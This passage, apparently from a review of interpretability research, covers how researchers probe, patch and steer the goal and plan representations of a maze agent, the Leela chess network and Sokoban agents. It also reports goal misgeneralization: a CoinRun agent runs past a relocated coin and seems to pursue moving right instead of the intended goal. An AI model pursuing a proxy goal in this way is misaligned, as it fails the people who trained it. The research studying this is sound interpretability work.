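The cheese vector also illustrates the problem with probes that work at every step. Researchers computed it at the starting square, and it still worked many squares later, so the cheese must contribute nearly the same pattern of activity wherever the mouse is. A probe for the cheese's position, trained at step 0, would probably succeed at step 20 as well. In an agent with memory, that pattern could be mistaken for a goal held throughout the episode, but this network has no memory and recomputes the pattern at every step.

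These edits show that certain activations influence the next action. They can't show whether an agent stores a goal over time or recomputes it at each step, because an edit repeated at every step would override the goal in either case. Testing this requires an edit at only one step in an agent with a hidden state, such as the Sokoban network or the networks that play the survival game Craftax.

### An agent that may not represent its goal at all

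Editing a network's goal representation also requires the network to have one. In CoinRun, a platform game, an agent runs to the right past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ran past it to the end.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent in the same way and let it hand over individual steps to an expert. They hoped that a misplaced coin would make the agent uncertain and lead it to ask for help, but it asked mostly at the far-right wall, after it had missed the coin.

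To see how much the timing of the requests could improve, Trinh and colleagues also trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when to call the expert. The controller that received the raw image called for help on 11.4% of steps with a coin present and on none without. The other, which received only the agent's internal representation of the image, called on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without. It tended to call near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. From this, they concluded that the agent's internal state appears not to represent the coin at all, which would explain why the agent had not asked for help when it came to one.

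That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The second controller had found a strategy that worked very well without the coin, so using any faint trace of the coin would have improved its performance little. The agent might also encode the coin in an early layer and discard that information before producing the representation that the controller received. Training a probe to detect the coin at each layer would test this more directly. Langosco and colleagues also found that their own agent, though trained only with coins at the end, missed misplaced coins less often than it would have if the coins had been invisible, so the coin must have had some effect on that agent.

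Langosco and colleagues also examined the agent's *critic*, the part of the network that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was there, and peaked just before the final wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases, as though it aimed only to keep moving right, not to reach the wall as the critic's estimates suggested. Such an agent can behave consistently throughout an episode without representing a destination, so its activations might contain no target for an experimenter to move.

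## Patching the look-ahead of a chess network

The maze mouse's activations mark where things are now. In chess, the right move often depends on what it makes possible two or three moves later, so a chess network is a good place to look for activations that encode future actions. Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is one of the strongest chess programs. Its neural network normally guides a search, in which the program tries out sequences of moves and evaluates the positions they lead to. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search. The network receives a position, runs once and gives every legal move a probability. A bot that plays this way has reached a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far above most amateurs' ratings.

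The network is a fifteen-layer transformer that treats the 64 squares of the board as a language model treats tokens. Each square has its own residual stream, and attention can carry information between any two squares in either direction. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore guessed that the network might also store information about future moves at the squares those moves involve.

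The released network takes the current position and the seven before it as input. Jenner and colleagues retrained it to use only the current position, because patching requires altered boards, which have no real history. The retrained version plays as well as the original. Like the mouse's network, it carries nothing from one move to the next, so the activation changes described below all happen across layers as it computes a single move.

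### Choosing the puzzles

The researchers started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best line of at least three moves. A "move" here is one player's turn, so the first and third moves belong to the same player. They kept a puzzle only if Leela gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves and a much smaller network gave none of them more than 10%. The opponent's reply also had to be easy to predict. This left about 22,500 puzzles that were hard to solve by rules of thumb and had a single line to look for inside the network.

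Filtering also raised the proportion of sacrifices. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece that just moved there.

In one of these puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook from d4 to h4. If Leela looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

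### From h4 to g6

For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted board by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They chose a change that made the winning move bad in Leela's evaluation but hardly affected the small network, which suggests that the change matters for a subtle reason. Then they ran Leela on the original board, replaced the activations at one square in one layer with those from the corrupted board, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the winning move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is its probability.

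In the knight puzzle, the corrupted square was h6. In an early layer, patching had the largest effect at h6, as expected, since the two boards differ only there. In a middle layer, the most important square was h4, where the rook would land two moves later. In a late layer, it was g6, which the network uses to score the knight move.

The same pattern held across the puzzles. At layer 10, patching the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the corrupted square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%. The landing square of the opponent's reply was less important. Jenner and colleagues are unsure why, but suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles.

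Information must get from h4 to g6. Each layer has 24 *attention heads*, and each head computes 4,096 weights that set how much information each square takes from every other. When the researchers patched the heads one at a time, one in layer 12, called L12H12, had by far the largest average effect. In 29.8% of puzzles, its largest weight was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first's. Setting this one weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles; a drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. The researchers describe the head as moving information "backward in time", meaning from the square of a later move to the square of an earlier one.

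Other heads have attention patterns that resemble the legal moves of a particular piece. Of the network's 360 heads, the researchers found 22 such heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. To test whether the network uses them to work out what a future move would achieve, they took the heads for the piece that would make the third move and blocked them from carrying information out of that move's landing square. In the knight puzzle, this would mean cutting the rook heads' connections from h4, except the one to the rook's current square. They tested this on puzzles with lines longer than three moves, so that there was still something to work out after the third. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, while the same cut in the heads for other pieces, or at a random square, had little effect.

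Finally, they trained a probe to find the landing square of the third move, $t_3$, given that of the first, $t_1$. Leaving out a constant, the probe computes

$$\Pr(t_3 = y \mid t_1) = \text{softmax}_y\left(h_y^\top U^\top V h_{t_1}\right)$$

where $h_y$ is the activations at square $y$, training sets the matrices $U$ and $V$, and the softmax turns the 64 scores into probabilities. In the knight puzzle the probe would receive g6 and should pick h4. Over all the test puzzles it was right 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

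The random network shows that the probe can't find the third move from the board on its own, though it might still decode the move from threats and open lines that training has made easier to read. Together, the three results fit the definition of a plan representation, since the activations encode a move two turns away and affect the present choice. They do not meet the stricter definition that Taufeeque and colleagues use for Sokoban, because Leela's activations are gone by the time the third move is due, so an edit at h4 can affect that move only by changing the first.

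### Longer lines and competing lines

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to longer lines with the same retrained network. He found effects from the squares of the fifth move and weaker effects from those of the seventh, the player's own fourth move. The probe for the seventh move did only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, and he places the limit of the network's look-ahead around that move.

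Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which of the first three moves land on the same square. In the group he calls 112, which includes the knight puzzle, the first two moves land on one square and the third on another. In the 122 group, the second and third moves share a square, and in the 123 group, all three moves land on different squares. L12H12 mattered most in the 112 group, and no single head had a strong effect in the other two. In longer lines, the fifth move's square had a strong effect when the third and fourth moves shared a square, but almost no effect when the fourth and fifth moves shared one.

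The same kinds of pattern mattered at moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 and 5 to 7, although Cruz found some exceptions. This suggests that the network has learned something more general than a separate rule for each depth. L12H12 was more important in puzzles that ended in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, was more important in those that did not.

Jenner and colleagues looked for only one line of play per puzzle. To find out whether Leela considers alternatives, Cruz searched four million puzzles for positions where Leela was split almost evenly between two first moves, each leading to a different line, and found about 600. Patching the landing square of one first move made Leela more likely to choose the other, as expected for competing moves. Patching the third move of one line often had the same effect. So the later moves in a line seem to affect whether Leela chooses its first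 move, even when Leela prefers the other line.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, reached a compatible result with a newer Leela network. They broke its computation into many small features and identified the hundred that most affected each of the two leading moves. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, and by less than 2% when the network was confident. The network therefore seems to process its candidate moves largely in parallel. Comparing two moves is still much more limited than the search by Leela's full program, which can visit hundreds of positions before choosing a move.

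### Solutions that disappear before the output

The look-ahead also doesn't always determine the move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move Leela would choose at each layer. They used a version of the *logit lens*, which sets the contributions of all later layers to zero and passes the result to the network's normal output. In many puzzles, which they call *forgotten puzzles*, the winning move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not at the final one.

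In one of their examples, Leela's preferred move changed as late as the final layer. The winning move led at every layer from 8 to 13, and at layer 13, the last before the final layer, it had a probability of 57%, compared with 9% for a quiet pawn move. The final layer reduced the winning move to 36.0% and raised the pawn move to 36.1%, so Leela would play the pawn move.

The researchers selected 8,648 forgotten puzzles with filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, and 23,601 solved puzzles for comparison. They gave the original network the earlier positions from each game. In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles the winning line involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the winning move with one that was neither a capture nor a check.

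Look-ahead may have failed in these positions, with an intermediate layer finding the right move by luck, or it may have worked before later layers overrode it. Luck is a serious possibility because the intermediate layers are weak players that often favour captures and checks, and many puzzles are solved by such moves. The policy read out at layer 10 was rated 1082 in the researchers' tournament, compared with 2268 for the full network.

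To decide between the two, Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, though smaller than in solved puzzles. Zeroing the single weight in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the winning move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The probe predicted the third move's landing square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% on solved puzzles.

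These results show that look-ahead was running, but not that it had produced the solution the network later dropped, so the researchers tested this too. They counted look-ahead as present if patching the third move's square had a larger effect than 95% of patches to random squares, as it did in 85.9% of the 5,597 forgotten puzzles they could test. In 2,068 of those puzzles, the winning move still ranked first just before the final layer. When the researchers cut the one weight in L12H12, the winning move lost its lead in 29.9% of these 2,068 puzzles, compared with 9.8% when they cut all the head's other weights instead. Cutting the matching weight in a second head as well raised the figure to 44.4%, compared with 7.5% for a control.

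The researchers treat these figures as minimums, because the information can also travel by other routes. Even so, more than half of the puzzles provide no direct evidence that the intermediate solution depended on look-ahead, and the network may have found some of those solutions by luck.

### Steering against caution

If later layers override the solution, something in them must favour another move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a general preference for safe play. They measured it with scores from Stockfish 8, an older chess program whose evaluation has readable parts such as king safety and threats. For a concept $c$, the preference at layer $\ell$ is the average change in the concept that its move probabilities would produce:

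$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\Delta c_m$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability of move $m$ at layer $\ell$, and $\Delta c_m$ is how much the move changes the score. In 10,000 positions from ordinary games between chess programs, the late layers progressively shifted probability toward moves that protected the player's own king and reduced the opponent's threats, and away from moves that created threats.

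This is only a correlation, so the researchers steered the network away from these preferences. The best setting added a vector at layer 13 that reduced the weight the network gave to the opponent's threats. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to about 92.4%. The network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it.

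That last figure is limited evidence that steering undoes an override. Leela fails every forgotten puzzle by definition, so steering could not make the score worse. Most of these puzzles also reward an aggressive move, so a push towards aggression could help without undoing any override. Indeed, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before when steering was applied.

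Steering much earlier, at layer 2, gave a more telling result. It recovered 240 forgotten puzzles, and in these the winning move's probability stayed close to its usual course through the middle layers. About three quarters of the gain in log odds came in the final layer. If steering had mainly helped the network find better solutions, the gain should have appeared in earlier layers.

The researchers also checked whether training had taught the network to prefer the quiet move. The policy network learns to match the results of the full program's search, so they ran that search on the forgotten puzzles. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the winning move, so training on these positions would have taught the network to play it. Sandmann and colleagues conclude that caution that works in ordinary games carries over to rare positions where it is wrong.

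But the network also doesn't seem to evaluate the forgotten puzzles as wins. It estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss as well as choosing moves, and its average estimate for a win was 21.6% in the forgotten puzzles, compared with 63.0% in the solved ones. The 21.6% estimate rose to 75.6% after the winning move was played. The researchers attribute the low initial estimate to the network's likely moves, most of which don't win. Still, "overridden" may suggest that the network had settled on a solution more firmly than it ever did.

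Lin and colleagues found a similar case in the newer network. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. When they removed a white pawn on g2 that was irrelevant to the mate, the mating move rose to 91.7%. Suppressing the feature that detects the pawn raised it to 90.6%. They attribute the mating move's original low figure to the network giving too much weight to defence. This is only one position, but it fits the account of the forgotten puzzles.

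### How common the look-ahead is

All this evidence comes from tactical puzzles, and most of it from puzzles chosen because simple rules fail on them. This selection may exaggerate how much Leela looks ahead. Jenner and colleagues largely accept this objection. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they suggest that chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly. The effects they measured were generally much weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. In those puzzles, cutting the key weight in L12H12 had less effect than cutting the other 4,095.

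The later studies add detail but don't settle how common look-ahead is. Cruz's groups confirm that the mechanism depends heavily on the kind of tactic. The forgotten puzzles show that look-ahead isn't confined to positions Leela solves, but they were selected with much the same filter. Nobody has measured how often look-ahead affects moves in ordinary games, where many positions call for no calculation.

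The name for this mechanism is also disputed. Leela may have memorised many patterns that span several moves, such as a sacrifice on one square that opens a line for a rook. Such a pattern would also make the rook's landing square important. Cruz says he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Either would count as look-ahead in the sense used here, but a general planning procedure should cope better with unfamiliar positions.

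### From one move to the next

None of these studies follows a line of play over successive moves, so they don't test whether a plan persists from one move to the next. Leela could play consistently just by recomputing its plan at each move. In the knight puzzle, once Black's pawn has taken the knight, Leela receives a new board and starts again. The rook move is now checkmate in one, so the network can find it without having foreseen it.

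Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles in which Leela favoured each of the player's moves when it received each position separately. For their "forgotten" puzzles, Sandmann and colleagues required this only of the moves after the first. Leela fails to start the winning line in these puzzles, but if someone else makes the first move, it gives each of the player's later moves a probability above 50%. An observer who saw only those later moves might think Leela was carrying out a plan, even though it would not have started the line itself.

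The original network also receives seven earlier positions as input, and could in principle use them to continue a line it had started. Before retraining it, Jenner and colleagues gave it the same position with a blank, repeated or invented history. The output usually changed little, but it sometimes changed a lot, and they could not explain why. Even if the network used the history to continue a line, it would be recomputing its plan from the earlier boards. To carry the plan itself forward, it would need a hidden state like the Sokoban network's.

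## Decoding a Sokoban agent's plan step by step

Sokoban takes place on a small walled grid, where the agent must push four boxes onto four targets. When the agent walks into a box, the box moves one square ahead, unless a wall or another box is in the way. The agent can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and if the corner isn't a target, the level becomes unsolvable. A box in the mouth of a corridor can also block the agent from everything beyond it. Some of these mistakes even earn reward at first, because the agent gets a point for any box that lands on a target, including one that blocks the way to the next box.

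### An agent with no planner built in

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, asked whether a network could learn to plan without any parts designed for planning. Their design is the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. Its hidden state has the same layout as the board, with a set of numbers for each square, and each layer updates a square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares. The most studied version has three recurrent layers, which it runs three times on every step:

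$$s_t = f(f(f(s_{t-1}, o_t), o_t), o_t)$$

Here $s_{t-1}$ is the hidden state from the previous step, $o_t$ is the current observation, and $f$ is one pass through the three layers, called a *tick*. The network learns from reward alone, with no built-in model of how boxes move and no procedure for trying out moves in advance. After a billion steps of training, it solved 99% of new levels. An agent built to simulate future moves with a learned model solved 84%.

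Guez and colleagues looked for evidence of planning in the agent's behaviour. For example, the agent solved considerably more levels when they made it wait at the start, as a planner with more time should. But behaviour alone doesn't show what the network computes while it waits.

### Two facts about every square

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own DRC agent and looked for a plan in its hidden state. They guessed that the plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and they tested two:

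- the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

Each has four possible directions and a fifth label, "never", for squares where the event won't happen again in the episode.

To label a square, a probe reads the 32 numbers that one layer's memory holds at that square after the last tick of a step, and gives each of the five labels a score. This takes only 160 weights, far too few to solve a Sokoban level. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes in other levels. Since "never" is the right label for most squares, they evaluated the probes by macro F1, which averages the five labels' F1 scores and so counts each of the rare directions as much as "never".

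For the agent's own movements, the probe on the third layer scored about 85 out of 100. For box movements, the probe on the second layer scored about 93. Baseline probes of the same kind, which read the raw observation of the square (wall, box, target and so on), scored 23 and 25. When the probes could read a three-by-three patch, the baselines gained more than 20 points, but the layer probes gained less than five. The network therefore seems to keep most of the information about a square at that square.

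The one-square baseline is easy to beat because no single square contains a route. Beating it shows that the network has brought in information from the rest of the board, which any competent player has to do. An untrained network of the same design, like the one Jenner and colleagues used for chess, would have been a stricter comparison. The scores also don't show whether the network stores its plan or recomputes it on every step.

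Bush and colleagues also tested whether the plan might be a list of moves, such as "left, left, up". They trained probes with 64 times as many weights, reading a whole layer at once, to predict the agent's action one to ten steps ahead. These probes did only slightly better than probes on the raw observation. The plan seems to be tied to places rather than times. This makes it easier to maintain, because it needs updating only where the agent or a box has just been, while every entry in a list of moves would have to shift at every step.

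### Labels that change while the plan stays the same

Those updates make it harder to see a change of plan in the probe's output. In an invented level, a corridor of seven squares has targets on squares 1 and 7, boxes on squares 2 and 6, and the agent on square 4. The agent will push the left box first, then walk back and push the right one, which takes six moves in total. The table shows the side from which it will next enter each square. For squares 1 and 7, the answer is always "never".

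| Moves made | Agent on | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 | Square 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | right | right | left | left | left |
| 1 | 3 | right | left | left | left | left |
| 2 | 2 | never | left | left | left | left |
| 3 | 3 | never | never | left | left | left |
| 4 | 4 | never | never | never | left | left |
| 5 | 5 | never | never | never | never | left |
| 6 | 6 | never | never | never | never | never |

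Every move changes one correct label, even though the agent follows the same plan throughout. The first move reverses the label for square 3, because the agent will cross that square again on the way back.

A real change of plan can be harder to spot. If the agent decided, before moving, to push the right box first instead, only the label on square 4 would differ from the top row. The box labels would still be "left" on square 2 and "right" on square 6. To detect a revision, researchers must therefore compare the decoded plan with the labels the earlier plan would produce after the moves already made, or keep the board unchanged.

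The scores also need careful interpretation, because the correct labels come from what the agent eventually did. If the network holds one plan at tick 2 and a different one at tick 5, a probe that reads the first plan perfectly still scores badly on it. A low score early in an episode may mean that the plan is unfinished, that the network later dropped it, or that the probe misread it.

### How the decoded plan forms

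To watch plans form, Bush and colleagues built levels by hand and drew the decoded box routes as arrows after each tick or step. In one level, the first arrows showed a box going down a corridor, the shortest way to its target. Pushing it that way would have blocked the corridor and cut the agent off from another box. Over the next few ticks, the arrows in the corridor disappeared and a longer route replaced them.

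In another level, the decoded plan sent two boxes to the same target for all three ticks of the first step. One of the boxes could reach no other target. During the first two ticks of the second step, the decoded plan changed to send the other box to a different target.

Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, and several grew during the same tick. The researchers compare this to a search from both ends, though Taufeeque and colleagues doubt that the network searches at all. These are chosen examples from levels designed to make the arrows easy to follow, so they show that such revisions happen but not how often. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave a team of AI research agents the same question and a trained network, but not the paper's results. The team's reports recovered an average of 8.33 of the paper's 11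 findings but missed the growth from both ends.

The researchers also changed the board during an episode. When they added a wall across a planned route, the decoded plan switched to another route over the following steps in all five examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan switched in three examples and stayed the same in two.

The two failures are the more interesting result because they look like an old plan persisting. A network that planned its route afresh from the current board would have had ample opportunity to find the shortcut. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network marks some routes as complete and stops working on them. But it might have missed the shortcut even without an earlier plan. Starting a new episode on the opened board would test this.

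The network also produced box routes in levels from which the researchers had removed the agent. In some of these levels, it formed a complete plan that later vanished entirely. The board still showed everything needed to recompute the plan, but the network neither kept it nor rebuilt it. Nobody has explained this, and such levels are very different from any the network saw in training.

### Giving the network time on a still board

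Bush and colleagues gave the agent five thinking steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, during which the board stayed still and the network ran for 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the plan decoded from each of the three layers came to match the agent's later behaviour more closely. The match also improved in a version with nine layers and only one tick per step, so the gain doesn't come only from repeated computation within a step.

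This is better evidence of persistence than any probe score from ordinary play. The observation is identical on every thinking step, so a network that started afresh each time would produce the same plan each time. The plan can improve only if the network uses results that earlier steps left in the hidden state. The experiment establishes this for a plan under construction, over a handful of steps, but not that a finished plan stays in place for the rest of the episode.

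The researchers used another set of levels to link the improvement to specific decisions. The agent started next to a box, with a target just beyond it at the mouth of a corridor and another box at the far end. Pushing the near box straight onto the target blocked the corridor and lost the level. The researchers varied the corridor's length and counted how many thinking steps the agent needed to solve at least half the levels. It needed none for corridors of two squares, one for six, two for ten and three for fourteen. In the longest corridors, the decoded path at first went straight into the near box. During the thinking steps, a second path grew back from the far box towards the entrance. When it reached the entrance, the plan changed to pushing the near box aside.

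Taufeeque and colleagues found a similar pattern in standard levels. Giving their DRC agent six thinking steps raised the share of medium-difficulty levels it solved by 4.7 percentage points. In the levels it solved only with those steps, the agent without them put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

But more thinking time doesn't always help. The success rate fell slightly beyond 16 thinking steps, and the network solved one unusual level with up to 16 steps but failed it with 32 or more. A good plan may decay while the network waits, as the plans did in the levels without an agent.

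### Fifty steps ahead, with and without a memory

Taufeeque and colleagues used probes that read all three layers together. They tested the probes on hard levels, leaving out the first five steps of each episode, when the plan is still forming. The box probe correctly predicted over 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. For comparison, half of the easier training levels take 30 steps or fewer to solve.

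The researchers also trained a ResNet, a feedforward network that keeps no memory between steps and so has to produce its plan from scratch each time. A probe on its activations still predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. So a probe can predict moves that early even if the network doesn't hold a plan in memory, at least in a game where nothing moves unless the agent moves it.

The ResNet's plan improved from layer to layer within a step but not from one step to the next, while the DRC agent's plan also improved over the first steps of the episode. This is some evidence that the DRC agent's plan didn't look better merely because less of the episode remained to be predicted, since the ResNet's episodes also had less and less left to predict and its scores didn't rise. The comparison is only a rough control, because the researchers tested the ResNet's probe on easier levels.

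The contrast also appears when the networks have a similar design. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers*, Anokhin, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained new Sokoban agents whose networks run through their layers only once per step. They used probes like those of Bush and colleagues to measure what share of an agent's future moves they could already decode. An agent with two layers began with a less complete plan than one with four, but it caught up over the next few steps and played almost equally well. Agents that carried a hidden state between steps needed only two to four layers for their best results at each computing budget. Agents without a hidden state did worse at every budget, and at the largest budget they were still improving at 16 layers. It seems that an agent can make do with fewer layers if it carries unfinished work from one step to the next.

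Sokoban may be an unusually good place to find a lasting plan. A long plan would be less useful in Mini PacMan, where ghosts chase the agent through a maze as it eats food. Bush and colleagues also examined a DRC agent in this game. They tried to decode the direction from which the agent would next enter each square. They had little success when they counted any later time in the episode, but did better when they counted only the next 16 steps. The decoded paths often led to a nearby pill or to a ghost the agent could eat, and large parts of them changed as the agent moved. In their presentation slides, Bush and colleagues call this planning with a "dynamic horizon". The results are preliminary, and the researchers suspect that their labels only approximate what the agent represents.

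### Pacing

The Sokoban agent sometimes walks in a circle and returns to its starting square without touching a box, even though each move incurs a small penalty. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that it gives the network more time to compute. In medium-difficulty levels, they recorded 13,702 such cycles, most of which began in the first five steps of an episode.

If they are right, the agent should pace when its plan is poor, and the plan should improve while it does. On hard levels, the box probe's F1 score averaged 51% when a cycle began, compared with 68% at the same point in episodes without one. The score rose by 0.96 points per step during cycles and by 0.60 outside them. The decoded plan also grew faster during cycles, by 2.03 squares per step compared with 1.37.

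The low starting score fits the explanation well, but the faster rise is weaker evidence, because a poor plan has more room to improve. The two distributions also overlap. Three further tests intervened on the pacing itself:

- Six thinking steps at the start of the episode removed about 75% of the cycles that would have begun in the first five steps.
- When the agent was about to begin a cycle, the researchers gave it the same number of thinking steps instead. In at least 60% of levels, it then followed the same path as before for 30 steps or more.
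- They retrained the agent with an extra action, standing still, and varied its cost. The cheaper it was, the more often the agent stood still in place of walking, while the total number of steps spent in cycles stayed roughly constant.

The second test is the most convincing, since it shows that the later effect comes mostly from the time spent and not the walk. Some cycles survived all three tests, and the researchers accept that a minority are probably accidents. They also trained a probe to detect whether the agent was in a cycle, and it scored only 31%. The network may not represent pacing as such, even though training has favoured the behaviour.

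Pacing is also evidence of memory. At the end of a cycle, the agent faces the same board as at the start but takes a different action. A feedforward agent that always took its highest-scoring action would repeat the cycle until time ran out. The hidden state must therefore have changed during the cycle, and the probe scores suggest that much of the change is in the plan.

### Sending the agent on a detour

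To find out whether the agent uses the plan, Bush and colleagues edited it in two sets of 200 handmade levels. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short path or a long one. In the other, it could push a box to its target by a short route or a long one. Left alone, it took the short option. The researchers added the probe's weight vector $w_k$ for a label $k$ to the activations $g$ at a chosen square:

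$$g' = g + w_k$$

On every step, the researchers added the vector for "never" along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the desired direction until the agent or the box had passed. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates in percent, with vectors from untrained probes as the baseline.

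| Layer edited | Agent's path, trained probe | Agent's path, random probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random vectors did surprisingly well on the agent's path, and their success varied between probes, with standard deviations above 30 points. Probably almost any strong disturbance along the short path can divert the agent from it. The box edits in the third layer are more persuasive, because random vectors rarely worked there. In the examples the researchers decoded, the plan had also moved to the long route, although they had added a direction at only that route's first square.

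The edits could also make the agent play better. In a third set of 200 levels, which resembled the corridor levels, the agent failed every level unless it had thinking steps. Editing the labels near the corridor's entrance let it solve levels it would otherwise have failed. The edits stopped once the agent had moved the near box, but by then the corridor was open, so the benefit lasted.

None of these experiments tests whether an edited plan persists, because the researchers repeated the edits for as long as needed, as Mini and colleagues did with the maze mouse.

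### What happens when the editing stops

Taufeeque and colleagues moved to hard levels, where a careless detour usually loses the game. They made the smallest change to the hidden state $h$ that would raise the probe's score for a chosen direction to a set value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert^2}\max(0,\ \alpha - h \cdot p)$$

Here $p$ is the probe's weight vector for that direction, and the scores for the other labels are set to zero. Edits to box directions worked 49% of the time on average and 82.5% in the best case, compared with 7% and 21% for edits to the agent's own directions.

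The success rates for the agent's path were above 90% in the handmade levels, but those levels always had a workable second path, and Bush and colleagues discouraged the first one along its whole length. In a hard level, the agent walks mostly to get into position for the next push, so a different direction at one square may make no sense. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude from their own handmade levels that the network prioritizes box directions over the agent's path.

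They also trained probes to predict which box the agent would move next and which target it would fill next. These are the closest things to subgoals in either study. The probes scored 74 and 54, but editing the activations they read changed the agent's behaviour in only about 5% of cases. The next subgoal may follow from the box routes, with no separate representation that the agent acts on.

Two small experiments tested how an edit affects the agent after the edit ends. In the first, the agent could reach a box by two equally good paths. Without an edit, it went three steps to the right, then turned back and went left. When the researchers edited its directions on the first step to favour one path, it followed that path all the way. The agent's position after that step can't fully explain this, because the unedited agent also set off to the right and still turned back. The edit seems to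 have changed the hidden state in a way that settled the choice, but the experiment used only one level.

In the second experiment, the researchers used box directions to impose a roundabout route in a nearly empty level. The agent followed this route for the four steps on which they edited its hidden state. They stopped editing on the fifth step, and the agent switched to a shorter route. This was the usual outcome when the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan.

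The recovery makes it harder to correct an agent by rewriting its plan once. Researchers can read the plan, and it influences what the agent does, but an imposed plan tends to last only if the network has no better one. The recovery also doesn't show how much of the original plan survived at the squares the researchers hadn't edited, which erasing the stored plan can test more directly.

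## Reading the weights of the Sokoban agent

A probe can show that the hidden state contains a plan, but not how the network builds or keeps it. Researchers can study that through the weights, which are the same on every square of every level. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) reexamined the network from the 2024 study and worked out what most of its parts do. The work appeared at a 2026 conference as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*.

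### One number for each square and direction

The half of the hidden state that matters most has 96 channels, which cover the board as the maze network's channels cover the maze. The researchers inspected every channel by hand. In 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, the values reflect the plan. For example, a high value at a square in a "box down" channel means the agent will push a box down if one is on that square. Twenty path channels represent box moves, ten represent the agent's own moves, and 29 combine several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mostly mark the targets, eight identify the next action, and 21 have no clear meaning.

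Some path channels use strongly negative values where others use positive ones, and the maps in many are shifted by a square or two. After the researchers corrected for both, a good channel by itself ranked a square where a move will happen above one where it won't about 95% of the time. Some channels predict moves within the next ten steps, and others predict moves up to 50 steps away. The channels record more than current positions. When the researchers predicted the box channels' values from current positions alone, the correlation with the actual values was only 21%, and adding future moves raised it to 66%.

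The researchers then edited the channels to change the agent's next move. The table compares the results with the probe edits from the 2024 study.

| What the researchers edited | Edits that worked (%) |
|---|---|
| Box channels | 86.3 ± 2.1 |
| Box probe | 82.5 ± 2.5 |
| Agent channels | 53.2 ± 2.1 |
| Agent probe | 20.7 ± 0.7 |
| Next-action channels (two kinds) | 98.9 ± 0.4 and 99.7 ± 0.2 |

The probe figures are the best-case scores, and the channel scores follow the same approach. The improvement is small for boxes, where the error ranges overlap, but large for the agent's own moves. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan without affecting it. They attribute the agent channels' lower score to cases where the agent was pushing a box, because those channels have no influence then. The next-action channels score highest, but they hold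 only one move.

### A route through a small level

The network updates all its channels repeatedly. In each update, the new value $h$ at a square depends on the board and on the previous values in the three-by-three patch around it. The researchers found that they could approximate the update as

$$h = o \cdot \tanh(\mu + i \cdot j)$$

where $\mu$ is a constant and the network computes $i$, $j$ and $o$ from the board and the nearby values. The number $j$ lies between 0 and 1, while $i$ and $o$ can be negative.

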